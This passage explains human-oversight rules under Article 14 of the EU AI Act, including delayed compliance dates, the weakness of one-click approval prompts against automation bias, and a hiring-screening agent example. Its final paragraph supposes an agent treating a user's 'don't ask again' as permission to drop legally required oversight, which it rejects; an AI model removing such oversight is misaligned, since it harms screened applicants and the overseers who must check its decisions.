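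Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve every output. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, where nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. This requirement doesn't apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

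These obligations will not apply to the uses listed above until 2 December 2027. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. For AI in products already subject to EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. The regulation attributes the delay partly to late technical standards. Most systems already on the market by the relevant date will have to comply only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

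When Article 14 does apply, a prompt with an "approve" button may not satisfy it. Anthropic's testers could have stopped the dangerous command with one click, but most did not. Awareness of automation bias may not help much either, since someone who knows that people over-rely on machines can still approve the fiftieth request without reading it. The requirement that people can oversee a system "effectively" is more demanding, but the article sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

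An agent that learns its user's preferences should treat a legal requirement of this kind as a fixed rule. If the accountant's firm used the agent to screen applicants and she clicked "don't ask again", the agent shouldn't take that as permission to remove human oversight. It could still ask how she wanted to do the checking, for example whether she would rather review a few applications each morning or all of them on Friday.
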